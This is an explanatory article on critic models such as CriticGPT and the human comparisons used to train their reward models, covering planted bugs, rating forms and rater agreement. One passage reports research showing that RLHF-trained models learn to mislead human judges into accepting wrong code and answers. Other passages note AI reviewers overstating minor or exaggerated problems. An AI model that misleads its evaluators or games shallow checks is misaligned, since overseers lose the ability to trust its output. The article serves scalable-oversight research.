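# Reward models trained on human comparisons of critiques

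## What a critic is and why people compare its critiques

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and writes a critique, a text that points out problems in the answer. AI companies build critics mainly to help people judge the output of other models. A well-documented example is CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues presented in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). OpenAI paid raters to compare several critiques of the same answer and trained CriticGPT on their judgements. CriticGPT learned to write the kinds of critiques the raters favoured, so its usefulness depends a good deal on how well they judged.

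A small Python function shows what a critic does. Suppose someone asks for a function that returns `n` separate empty lists. The answer `return [[] for _ in range(n)]` is correct because it builds a new list on every pass. The answer `return [[]] * n` is shorter and prints the same output, but it repeats a single list `n` times, so a number added to the first list appears in all of them. Python's *Clarify documentation on multiplying a sequence*, a revision of the language's official manual, explains that the items "are not copied; they are referenced multiple times" and warns that this often causes problems for new programmers.

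A critic like CriticGPT takes the request and the faulty function and returns plain text in a set format. It quotes a passage from the answer, here `[[]] * n`, and writes a comment below it, such as "This creates multiple references to the same list." A critique can contain several of these comments, some right and some wrong.

### Learning from comparisons

Critics are needed because of a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps for summaries of Reddit posts. A model generates sample summaries, people compare them, and the model is optimized using those comparisons.

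The researchers started with a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and sampled summaries of each post from it and from other sources. People then picked the better of two summaries. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores a text by predicting how highly people would rank it. They then used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the summarizer, by trial and error, towards summaries with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

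Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one part of what is now a longer training process. Another part is a newer method in which the reward comes from something a program can verify, such as the result of a mathematics problem. Human comparisons remain useful where no such check exists, as with critiques, which are free text and can't be graded by a test suite.

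### Flaws that the judges miss

A reward model fitted to human choices reproduces people's oversights. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) warns that models may learn to give answers that look good but contain errors people systematically fail to notice. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (OpenAI, 2024) adds that the problem gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtler. The list function is an easy example, since a judge who runs it once with `n` equal to three sees three empty lists and approves.

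Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much more often people accept a model's wrong answers after RLHF. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points, and the share of wrong answers people accepted on the reading questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

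These models were small, with seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. In the programming task, a program earned its reward by passing the two easiest unit tests for its problem. This stood in for human checking, because people in a pilot study had tended to write a couple of simple tests and stop there. The programming result therefore shows what happens when training rewards programs for passing a shallow check. The reading result is closer to ordinary RLHF, since its reward came from a model fitted to human judgements.

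Unaided human judgement looks weak on hard cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gathered verdicts from 416 people on 3,957 items that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as recognising an unsafe plan. Groups of three, voting without help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and a current model on its own was right on 65.3%. The researchers deliberately chose material on which both people and models make mistakes, so the human figure describes the cases where a developer most needs a reliable judge, not everyday answers.

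### The bet that checking is easier than finding

Critics assume that a person can recognise a flaw once it is pointed out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give the example of code in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In the list function, a person has to suspect the multiplication sign to find the bug, but can check it with two lines of code that put something into the first list and then print all the lists.

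They supported the bet with an analogy from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a fast procedure can check, however hard those solutions are to find. A person who judges answers plays the part of the fast procedure. With a critic to help, the same person can in principle handle a larger class of problems, of the form:

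*Is there an answer A such that, for every critique C, the person does not recognise C as a valid objection to A?*

The models search for A and for C. The person supplies only the innermost step, the verdict on one critique of one answer.

Everything then depends on that verdict, which is harder to reach than the analogy suggests. Saunders and colleagues conceded that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Confirming a true complaint and dismissing a false one can also take very different amounts of effort. If a critique claims that the correct version of the list function fails on some unusual input but does not name the input, the rater has to think through each unusual input. Saunders and colleagues also conceded that some tasks cannot be reduced to easier ones. Judging a climate plan raises hard economic questions, which may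 depend on climate forecasts.

Some direct evidence comes from people. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Participants rotated between answering unaided, writing an assessment of two earlier answers before answering, and reading two answers and two assessments before answering. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6% over these stages, with about 15 minutes spent at each. In Chinese reading comprehension, the time also fell, from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

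The experiment is only mild evidence for the bet. Much of the gain comes from pooling more people's work. When the researchers compared the last stage with a majority vote over several first-level assessments that took the same total effort, the advantage shrank to four points in mathematics and to between zero and 2.6 points in the other four subjects. The participants were also answering exam questions and were never asked whether a particular critique was valid, which is what a rater of critiques has to decide.

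Some developers now think the old rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one is reversed for coding agents, which are models that carry out programming work over many steps. The Qwen Team (2026) argued in *The Verification Horizon* that producing a sophisticated candidate solution has become easy and that reliably verifying it is the harder problem, because any test captures only part of what the user wanted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported a seemingly opposite result in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. OpenAI's automated code reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs in a test set while using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing a change.

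These claims are compatible because certifying that a program does everything its user wanted means ruling out every flaw, while rejecting it requires finding only one. Critics rely on the second task being easier. But the reviewer's test set contained only bugs that people had already identified, so its score doesn't show how many flaws nobody has noticed.

### Critics that imitate people

CriticGPT's closest predecessor is the critic that Saunders and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2022. Their models wrote and criticised summaries of one aspect of a text, for example a story's setting. They split the work into separate tasks and trained a single model on all of them together. With Q for the question, A for the answer and C for the critique, the main tasks carry over to the list function as follows:

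| Task | Input and output | With the list function |
|---|---|---|
| Base task | Q → A | Write the function; the model offers `[[]] * n` |
| Critiqueability | Q, A → yes or no | Does the answer contain flaws? Yes |
| Critique | Q, A → C | "This repeats one list `n` times" |
| Helpfulness | Q, A, C → yes or no | Is this critique valid and helpful? Yes |
| Refinement | Q, A, C → new A | Rewrite the function to build a new list each time |

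The critic learned by imitation. Raters wrote critiques of model-written summaries, about 15,000 of them in the training set, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict those texts word by word. The helpfulness task worked differently. Raters looked at between 8 and 16 model-written critiques of an answer and marked each as helpful or not, which gave nearly 42,000 labels for training. From the model's predictions of these labels the researchers computed a helpfulness score, the probability of "yes" as a share of the two options:

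Pr[yes] / (Pr[yes] + Pr[no])

The model can use this score to pick the best of N critiques: it writes N critiques of the same answer, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The researchers chose critiques this way for the refinement task, where a larger N seemed to give better rewrites, though the results were noisy. They also sorted critiques by the same score before showing them to raters, who found about 50% more flaws in summaries with these critiques than without them.

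The helpfulness score is already a simple reward model, but it comes from judgements of critiques one at a time. Suppose one critique of the list function points out the shared list and another says that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. Both are true, and a lenient rater could mark both as helpful. The remark about the name is a nitpick, a complaint too minor to be worth making, but a yes/no label can't record how much less helpful it is than the other critique. A rater who sees the two side by side can rank one above the other. Saunders and colleagues asked raters to rank the helpful critiques but did not use the rankings.

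They did no reinforcement learning either. Picking the best of N critiques selects from what the critic already tends to write and leaves the critic unchanged. As they noted, a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to produce a critique that no rater would have written, which limits its use as a tool for catching what people miss. The model also showed signs of unused ability. On the summaries, it was better at telling which of two answers was worse than at writing a critique that exposed the difference, and larger models did not close the gap. On some artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, the model was better at writing the critique than at telling which answer was worse, so the gap may depend on the task.

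### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues keep the input and output of the 2022 critic but change the training, using larger models and real programming requests from ChatGPT's training data. They sample several critiques of each answer, and raters fill in a form about each critique that includes rating its overall quality relative to the others shown. The researchers fit a reward model to these rankings and use PPO to train the critic to score well on it. When the critic is used, a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes it add further comments, then selects among the resulting critiques by reward score plus a bonus for length.

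This work all dates from the GPT-4 era. Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and OpenAI's later code reviewer, wrote with colleagues in 2025 that CriticGPT suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. The later reviewer can search a whole code repository and run the code.

For most of the training data, a rater first breaks the answer on purpose. The rater takes code that ChatGPT wrote, such as the correct list function, and changes the return line to `[[]] * n`. The rater then describes the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing a colleague's work, and checks that an existing critic misses it at least some of the time. An error added this way is a planted bug, while a natural bug is one that a model made by itself.

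Planting a bug in an answer makes critiques of that answer easier to judge. Raters who compare critiques of an untouched answer may not be able to verify an obscure complaint, and may not notice a serious problem that every critique missed, so style can sway their choice. Many untouched answers also have no severe flaw, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. When a bug is planted, the person who planted it also judges the critiques and, as OpenAI explained, can easily tell which ones caught it. Any other complaint in a critique still has to be checked in the ordinary way.

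The rater then compares four critiques of the broken function. Three come from models, and the fourth is the rater's own description of the bug.

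## What raters are asked about each critique

CriticGPT's raters see the four critiques side by side, with nothing to indicate who or what wrote them. For the broken list function, `return [[]] * n`, a rater might compare these invented examples:

- A: "This repeats one list `n` times, so a change to the first list shows up in all of them."
- B: "All the entries are the same list, so changing one changes them all. The function also crashes when `n` is zero."
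- C: "The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. There is no comment explaining what the function does."
- D: "Every entry is the same list, so an item added to one appears in all. The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive."

Critique A is the rater's own description of the bug, which McAleese and colleagues call the "gold critique". Only B contains a false claim, that the function crashes when `n` is zero. The function returns an empty list in that case.

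Raters can recognise their own words even when the source is hidden. Length is another clue to the source, because in the training data with planted bugs, critiques written by people averaged 126 tokens (word fragments) and those written by models averaged 310. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem when they rated 951 critiques of arguments about philosophy, politics and AI safety for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They hid each critique's source, but it was often obvious that a language model had written the text.

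Raters judge the critiques together because people's scores are more consistent within one comparison than across many. McAleese and colleagues therefore look at the order of the scores. If one critique gets 1 out of 7 for comprehensiveness and another gets 2, the second counts as more comprehensive, even if a more generous rater would have given them 5 and 6.

### The six questions

For each critique, the rater answers six questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

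| Question | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the reference bug? | Definitely missed | Unsure | Definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | Unsure | All problems mentioned |
| Does it have at least one nitpick? | No | Unsure | Yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | No | Unsure | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Unsure | Very concise |
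| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | (no label) | The best |

The reference bug is the planted bug, whose description appears above the question. This question is known as critique-bug inclusion (CBI), and a rater who planted several bugs answers it once for each. Untouched answers have no reference bug, so the question does not apply to them.

The question about severe problems measures comprehensiveness, so a critique that catches the planted bug can still score low if it misses a serious flaw in ChatGPT's original code. A fake, or hallucinated, problem is a claimed problem that does not exist.

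Because a 4 usually means "unsure", many of the answers record the rater's confidence. A 7 for fake problems means the rater is certain that the critique contains at least one, regardless of how many there are.

Raters also explain their scores in writing. A more experienced reviewer checks a random selection of each rater's tasks, with a median of 14% checked per rater. Raters can ask general or task-specific questions in a Slack channel.

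For the overall rating, the researchers told raters to favour critiques that are accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. Style and general usefulness also count. The paper gives no weights for these qualities, so raters must weigh them against each other themselves.

The overall rating matters most because the reward model learns from the ranking it produces. The other questions mainly help the researchers measure how good a critic is. They may also influence training, since a rater who has just looked for fake problems will probably give a critique that contains them a lower overall rating.

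### Why one question is not enough

McAleese and colleagues explain their choice of questions by describing two critiques of a faulty program that are hard to rank. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes two minor complaints, both true, and misses the bug. Critiques B and C are such a pair. The researchers consider the critique that found the bug "arguably more useful" despite its error, but a rater who puts accuracy first could reasonably disagree.

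If raters gave each critique only a single score, the researchers couldn't tell why a critic's average had risen. The critic might have found more bugs, made fewer false claims or only written in a more pleasing style.

A review can be better on some of these qualities and worse on others, as a large survey of scientific reviews shows. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from AAAI-26, a major AI conference that gave each of 22,977 papers one AI-written review alongside the human ones. Authors and committee members rated reviews on nine criteria, using a five-point scale of agreement. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents also found them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their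 own, by 0.22. Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to respond, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the scores. The CriticGPT study reduced that risk by hiding the source of each critique from raters.

Asking several questions doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the rater still has to combine the answers into one overall rating. Cooper and colleagues wrote a rule for this. They score a critique's strength, meaning how far it refutes the claims it attacks, and its centrality, meaning how much the argument depends on those claims. Both run from 0 to 1, and the overall score starts from their product.

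Adding a false claim to a sound critique lowers a separate correctness score but normally leaves this product unchanged. The rater then adjusts the overall score for errors, clarity and irrelevant material. If a critique contains a perfect refutation but is unclear and full of errors, its overall score might fall from 1.0 to 0.5. Under this rule, B scores much higher than C, whose complaints are true but have almost no bearing on whether the function works.

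### Scoring the four critiques

Here is how a rater might fill in CriticGPT's form for the list function. All of the scores are invented.

| Question | A: the bug (rater's own) | B: the bug and a false claim | C: two nitpicks | D: the bug and a nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference bug included | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| No severe problem missed | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| At least one nitpick | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
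| At least one fake problem | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Concise | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overall | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Higher scores are better except in the rows for nitpicks and fake problems. Critique A does at least as well as the others on each of the first five questions, so it ranks first. D ranks above C for the same reason.

B's rank depends on how much its false claim counts. The researchers ask for accuracy, and D's unnecessary remark about the name is at least true, so D should beat B. B should beat C, which misses the only serious problem and offers only nitpicks. The ranking is therefore A, D, B, C.

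The result also depends on the rater noticing that B is wrong. Here the rater can check in a few seconds by calling the function with zero. If the claim had been about a rare behaviour of an unfamiliar library, the rater might have answered "unsure", and B could have come out just below A.

### Recall, precision and length

The questions about the reference bug and missed severe problems resemble recall, the share of real errors that a critic finds. The question about fake problems resembles precision, the share of a critic's claims that are right. The nitpick question resembles precision only loosely, because a nitpick can be true, but both penalise comments a reader would be better off without.

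McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to score better on the recall-like questions but are also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated problems. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each comment has a 20% chance of describing the planted bug and a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. Then a critique with k comments has these chances:

- of catching the bug: 1 − 0.8^k
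- of making at least one false claim: 1 − 0.9^k

With one comment, the chances are 20% and 10%. With five, they are 67% and 41%, and with ten, 89% and 65%. Real comments are not independent, but both chances should still rise with length.

The wording "at least one" weakens the penalty for length, because the first fake problem can move a critique from 1 to 7 on that question and any others don't change the score. Only the concision score and the overall rating can penalize additional false claims.

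Some newer methods count the claims in a critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model matches the points in a generated critique to those in critiques that people wrote. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of generated points, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of human points. The two are then combined into a single score called F1. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses an equivalent formula:

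F1 = 2M / (a + h)

Here *a* is the number of claims in the critique, *h* is the number of points on a checklist made from human feedback, and *M* is the total value of the matches between them. Both works apply these scores to critiques that compare two answers, but the arithmetic also works for the list function. Suppose the checklist has only one point, the shared list, although *EnGRICH*'s checklists have three to seven. Critique A has one claim, which matches, so it scores 1. Critiques B and D each have two claims, one of which matches, so both score 2/3. Critique C has no matches and scores 0.

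B and D tie because a false claim and a true but trivial one both fail to match the checklist, so the count penalizes them equally. It would give the same penalty for pointing out a serious problem that the human critics overlooked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also includes a separate check, in which a model scores a critique's accuracy against the answers. CriticGPT's raters can distinguish all three cases if they verify each claim.

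### Where the form is weak

Raters typically scored their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did, but did not always rank them first. They occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive, which is understandable because the gold critique covers only the bugs the rater planted and can leave out flaws already in the code.

The inflated scores affect a large part of the training data, because four critiques form six pairs and the gold critique is in three of them. If it ranks too high, the reward model may learn to overvalue features that gold critiques share, such as brevity.

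McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem when they evaluated finished critics by making sure no one rated their own critique. The raters could still see a description of the known bug. The training data could have been collected the same way, but a new rater would have had to study the code first, while the person who planted the bug already knew the code.

It is also unclear what counts as a nitpick. OpenAI describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful", so raters must judge both size and helpfulness. The complaint about the name `n_lists` is small, but whether it is helpful depends on the reader. Someone who needs the function once can ignore it, while a team that will maintain the code for years might want a better name.

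One of CriticGPT's critiques is harder still to classify. A user had asked for a function that opens files but refuses any outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly identified this as insecure, since a directory with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would pass. It then listed a second problem, that the function opened files only for reading, which it said could create vulnerabilities.

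The function does only read files, but the warning is exaggerated. One rater could call the comment a nitpick and another a fake problem. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT sometimes overstates how severe an issue is, but none of the six questions covers exaggeration directly.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) drew these boundaries differently in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists judge 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant, meaning the review would be better without it. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

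Under this scheme, B's claim about a crash fails at the first step, while the complaint about the name passes it and then gets a low rating for significance. Judging every criticism separately also removes the problem with "at least one", because each false claim counts. But it takes time; the scientists spent 469 hours on the task, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism.

Their results also show that the distinction still matters for newer models. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of the three judgements, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But one recurring weakness of the AI reviewers was that they were too critical of minor issues.

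CriticGPT's form has no separate question about how severe a bug is, so a critique that finds a crash and one that finds a leak of private data could get the same answers to the first five questions. Any difference in severity can only affect the overall rating, which also reflects style and everything else. McAleese and colleagues chose to leave this question out. They did collect severity ratings when they compared planted bugs with natural ones, and the planted bugs were more severe.

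There is a case for leaving severity to the overall rating. Cooper and colleagues asked raters to score something similar, centrality, and found that raters often couldn't separate it from strength. Suppose a critique says that a voting system is bad because it violates an essential criterion, but the criterion is actually unimportant. One rater could call this a failed attack on a central claim, and another a successful attack on a trivial one. The ambiguity was so common that the researchers stopped resolving disagreements about either score and compared only the product of the two. A severity question might have caused similar confusion, although the consequences of a bug in code are often easier to identify than the point of a philosophical argument.

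### Other ways to rate a critique

Instead of ranking critiques against each other, raters can score each one on a scale that describes what the scores mean. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) used such a scale in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, a study at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They recruited 7,740 people to evaluate reviews of submitted papers on a seven-point scale. A generic review that could apply to any paper gets a 1, and a review that contributes a unique and crucial piece of information can get a 7. These scores can be compared between papers. CriticGPT's overall rating only places a critique among the four shown, so a critique rated 7 could still be poor if the other three were worse.

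The evaluators also said how far they agreed with four statements about each review, on a five-point scale:

- it shows an adequate understanding of the paper
- it covers all the required aspects
- it supports its evaluations well
- it gives the authors constructive feedback

Coverage on the NeurIPS form resembles comprehensiveness on CriticGPT's, but it is easier to satisfy. Under the NeurIPS guidance, a review should comment adequately on a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and on its strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer can largely do this by writing something under every heading, and evaluators gave artificially padded reviews higher scores, most of all for coverage. CriticGPT's raters have to consider which severe problems a critique missed, so they must look for problems themselves. They also answer questions about nitpicks and concision, which were not on the NeurIPS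 form, but none about whether a critique helps someone fix the answer. That omission suits CriticGPT's purpose, since a person judging an answer needs to know what is wrong with it but not how to fix it.

Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) used a single score in *Digital Socrates*. They trained critics to assess the explanations that models give for their answers to multiple-choice questions. Annotators rated each critique from 0 (bad) to 3 (very good). The researchers left out a middle option so that annotators had to decide whether a critique was acceptable, and used only critiques that scored 2 or 3 for training. CriticGPT's raters can answer "unsure", which avoids forcing them to judge claims they cannot verify but gives less information. A single score is easier to justify in *Digital Socrates* because each critique identifies only the most significant flaw, so a critic has less opportunity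 to mix one good point with several bad ones.

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for critics, also used one quality score per critique, but had three to five trained annotators score each critique. The researchers then inspected 5% of the work and sent it back for revision if they found too many errors. CriticGPT's second reviewers checked a larger share, but of work done by a single rater.

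*CriticEval* also has its own version of a gold critique. GPT-4 drafted it and people corrected it, because annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or severe problems. When GPT-4 scores other critiques from 1 to 10, the reference critique's score is fixed at 8, so a better critique can score higher.

A reference critique can greatly change the rating. In one case, a model responded to a request for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, with a repetitive list of vegetables and other ingredients. The critique of this answer said only that the recipe was missing. GPT-4 gave the critique an 8 without a reference, but a 2 when it was also shown a reference critique that described four problems.

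Annotators also sorted the failures of model-written critiques into categories, because a score of 2 does not show what was wrong with a critique. The categories included missed errors, false claims of error, and repetitive or irrelevant text. Missed errors and poor suggestions for revision were the most common failures in critiques of single answers. CriticGPT's raters record much of this information while they compare critiques, but they do not record the quality of suggestions.

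## How far raters agree on critique quality

Two raters who fill in CriticGPT's form for the same four critiques may rank them differently. Critique B, for example, finds the shared list but also makes a false claim about a crash. One rater might rank it second and another third. The reward model is trained on both rankings, so it matters how often raters differ and why.

### Two ways to measure agreement

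Pairwise agreement is the share of critique pairs on which two raters prefer the same critique. Suppose one rater ranks the critiques of the list function A, D, B, C and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Four critiques form six pairs, and the raters disagree only about B and D, so their pairwise agreement is five out of six, or 83%. Two raters who ranked at random would agree on about half the pairs, so 60% agreement is low.

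Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It works for single ratings as well as for preferences, and with any number of raters. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the disagreement between the raters, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if their answers had nothing to do with the items. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

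In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers sort ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are critiques and the observers judge whether each contains a nitpick. Both answer "no" for five critiques and "yes" for one, and they differ on the other four, so they agree 60% of the time. Because 14 of their 20 answers are "no", two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ 44.2% of the time. The raters differed 40% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or about 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

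On a scale from 1 to 7, alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement. One version squares the gap between two scores, so a 1 against a 7 counts 36 times as much as a 6 against a 7. When raters choose between two equally common answers, alpha is roughly twice the pairwise agreement minus one, so 70% agreement gives an alpha of about 0.4.

Both measures describe consistency. If two raters believe the same false claim, they agree perfectly.

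### Agreement in the CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues calculated alpha for four of the questions on their form, for critiques of code with planted bugs. Raters agreed most on whether a critique caught the reference bug. They agreed less on whether it was comprehensive, whether it contained a nitpick and whether it contained a hallucinated problem. The researchers published these results as bar charts without printed values, so only the broad pattern is reliable.

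The pattern makes sense because only the reference bug comes with a description that raters can compare with the critique. For the other questions, they must rely on their own reading of the code or idea of what is too minor to mention.

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two raters preferred the same critique overall. Raters often disagreed about critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings, where they had no description of a known bug. Agreement was clearly higher on code with planted bugs, where raters saw a description of the bug. The researchers attribute the low agreement on ordinary code to subjective differences between raters, and suggest that a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete to judge by.

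This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description, because the code also differed. Planted bugs are more severe than natural ones, so missing one may be a more obvious failure. A cleaner test would give the same critiques to two groups of raters and show the description to only one group.

A known bug also helps more with some pairs than with others. It settles the choice between A, which catches the shared list, and C, which misses it. It says nothing about B and D, which both catch the bug, and raters still have to weigh B's false claim against D's nitpick. If each critique catches the bug with probability p, independently of the others, the share of pairs in which only one critique catches it is:

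2p(1 − p)

The share of pairs in which only one critique catches the bug is 50% when critiques catch half of the bugs, but only 18% when they catch 90%. Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters agree on 95% of those pairs and 60% of the rest. Overall agreement would then fall from about 78% to 66% as the critics improved.

Harder bugs can offset this. During data collection, the researchers twice updated the critic that raters tested their planted bugs against. This kept up the supply of pairs in which only one critique catches the bug.

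### Training without planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of untouched code. These critics did much worse on both natural and planted bugs. The researchers suspect that the lower agreement between raters produced a worse reward model, which produced a worse critic.

The result on natural bugs is more informative, because a critic trained on planted bugs has an obvious advantage when tested on them. Natural bugs are a different kind of error, so familiarity with the test can't fully explain that result.

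Noise is only one possible cause. Even perfectly consistent raters could not have made up for the shortage of severe flaws in untouched code. The critics may also have had less data, since leaving out the answers with planted bugs would remove more than half of the full training set. The paper's token counts imply that the set had about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 without. GPT-4, not people, answered the rating questions for this test.

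One way to test the researchers' suspicion would be to have several people rank the critiques of each untouched answer and train on their combined ranking. If noise was the main problem, the critics should improve.

### Reviews of reviews at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS 2022 study of peer reviews measured agreement on a similar task, in which evaluators usually had no known flaw to look for. Goldberg and colleagues collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Whenever two evaluators had scored the same two reviews, the researchers checked whether both had ranked them in the same order. Excluding ties, this gave 25,346 comparisons for the overall score.

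Evaluators disagreed on 28–32% of these comparisons, depending on the question. They disagreed about as often on narrower questions, such as whether a review supported its evaluations, as on the overall score. Unlike these questions, the one about CriticGPT's reference bug gives raters something definite to look for.

To find out where the differences came from, the researchers fitted a simple model:

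score = quality + rater offset + noise

A critique's quality is the same for every rater. The rater offset is how generous or harsh a rater is in general. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a passage that one rater misread or happened to like.

The researchers estimated how much each part varies. Relative to a variance of 1 for quality, the noise had a variance of 1.467. The offset had a variance of 0.441 among external reviewers, who had relevant expertise but had not handled the paper. Quality's share of the variation in their scores is therefore:

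1 / (1 + 0.441 + 1.467) ≈ 34%

If one person scores two reviews, the same offset applies to both and drops out of the comparison. Quality's share then rises to:

1 / (1 + 1.467) ≈ 41%

This supports CriticGPT's practice of having one rater judge four critiques together. But the gain is modest, because most of the variation comes from noise, which remains even when one person makes the comparison. Authors were less suitable judges of reviews of their own papers. Their offsets had a variance of 0.780, which lowers quality's share of the variation to 31%.

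In this model, "quality" means whatever evaluators respond to in common, including shared biases such as the higher scores they gave to padded reviews. "Noise" includes real differences of opinion about what a good review does.

The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement. The model implies that two evaluators should put two randomly chosen reviews in the same order about 63% of the time. The observed figure was about 70%, but it excludes ties, which often occur when two reviews are close in quality. About 29% of the pairs were tied on the overall score. Settling those with a coin toss would have reduced agreement to about 64%, close to the model's prediction. McAleese and colleagues did settle ties at random, so their agreement figures would have been higher under the NeurIPS method of excluding ties.

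### What noise costs the reward model

Agreement between raters can be turned into an estimate of how often each one is right. Assume that one critique in every pair is really better, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement a is:

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

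p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

With 70% agreement, each rater is right about 82% of the time. Nearly one preference in five then points the wrong way.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two critiques predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers the higher-scoring critique. If raters pick the better critique 82% of the time, the gap is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the two critiques about 1.5 apart, even if a careful expert would always choose the same one.

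The same calculation for other levels of agreement gives:

| Agreement between two raters | Each rater is right | Largest gap in reward | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66% | 0.7 | 73% |
| 60% | 72% | 1.0 | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 1.5 | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 2.1 | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | 2.9 | 99% |

Noise of this kind shrinks the gaps but doesn't reverse them, so with enough comparisons the reward model still learns which critique is better. The last column shows the benefit of taking the majority judgement of three people, which costs three times as much per pair. A developer could instead spend that money on single judgements of three times as many critiques, as CriticGPT's researchers largely did.

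The 82% estimate is optimistic for two reasons. First, pairs differ in difficulty. If raters always agree on some pairs and guess on others, a given level of agreement corresponds to lower average accuracy. In the NeurIPS model, where many reviews are close in quality, an evaluator would pick the better of two reviews only about 72% of the time.

The other reason is that raters' mistakes are often not independent. If a confident tone misleads two raters in the same way, their shared mistake counts as agreement. The formula then overstates how often they are right, and a majority vote does not help.

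### Comparisons, scores and pooled judgements

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal work, shows both how well pooling judgments can work and where it fails. Fifty-one lawyers judged texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. The model was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work, so the texts had an intended order of quality. Each lawyer compared texts in pairs on some tasks and, on others, scored each text with a rubric, a checklist that legal experts had written for that task.

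| | Comparing two texts | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the intended order, single judgements | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooled judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical. About a third of the lawyers' individual comparisons contradicted the intended order. But the study collected 1,530 comparisons, about 17 for each pair of quality levels on each task, and combining them recovered the order almost perfectly.

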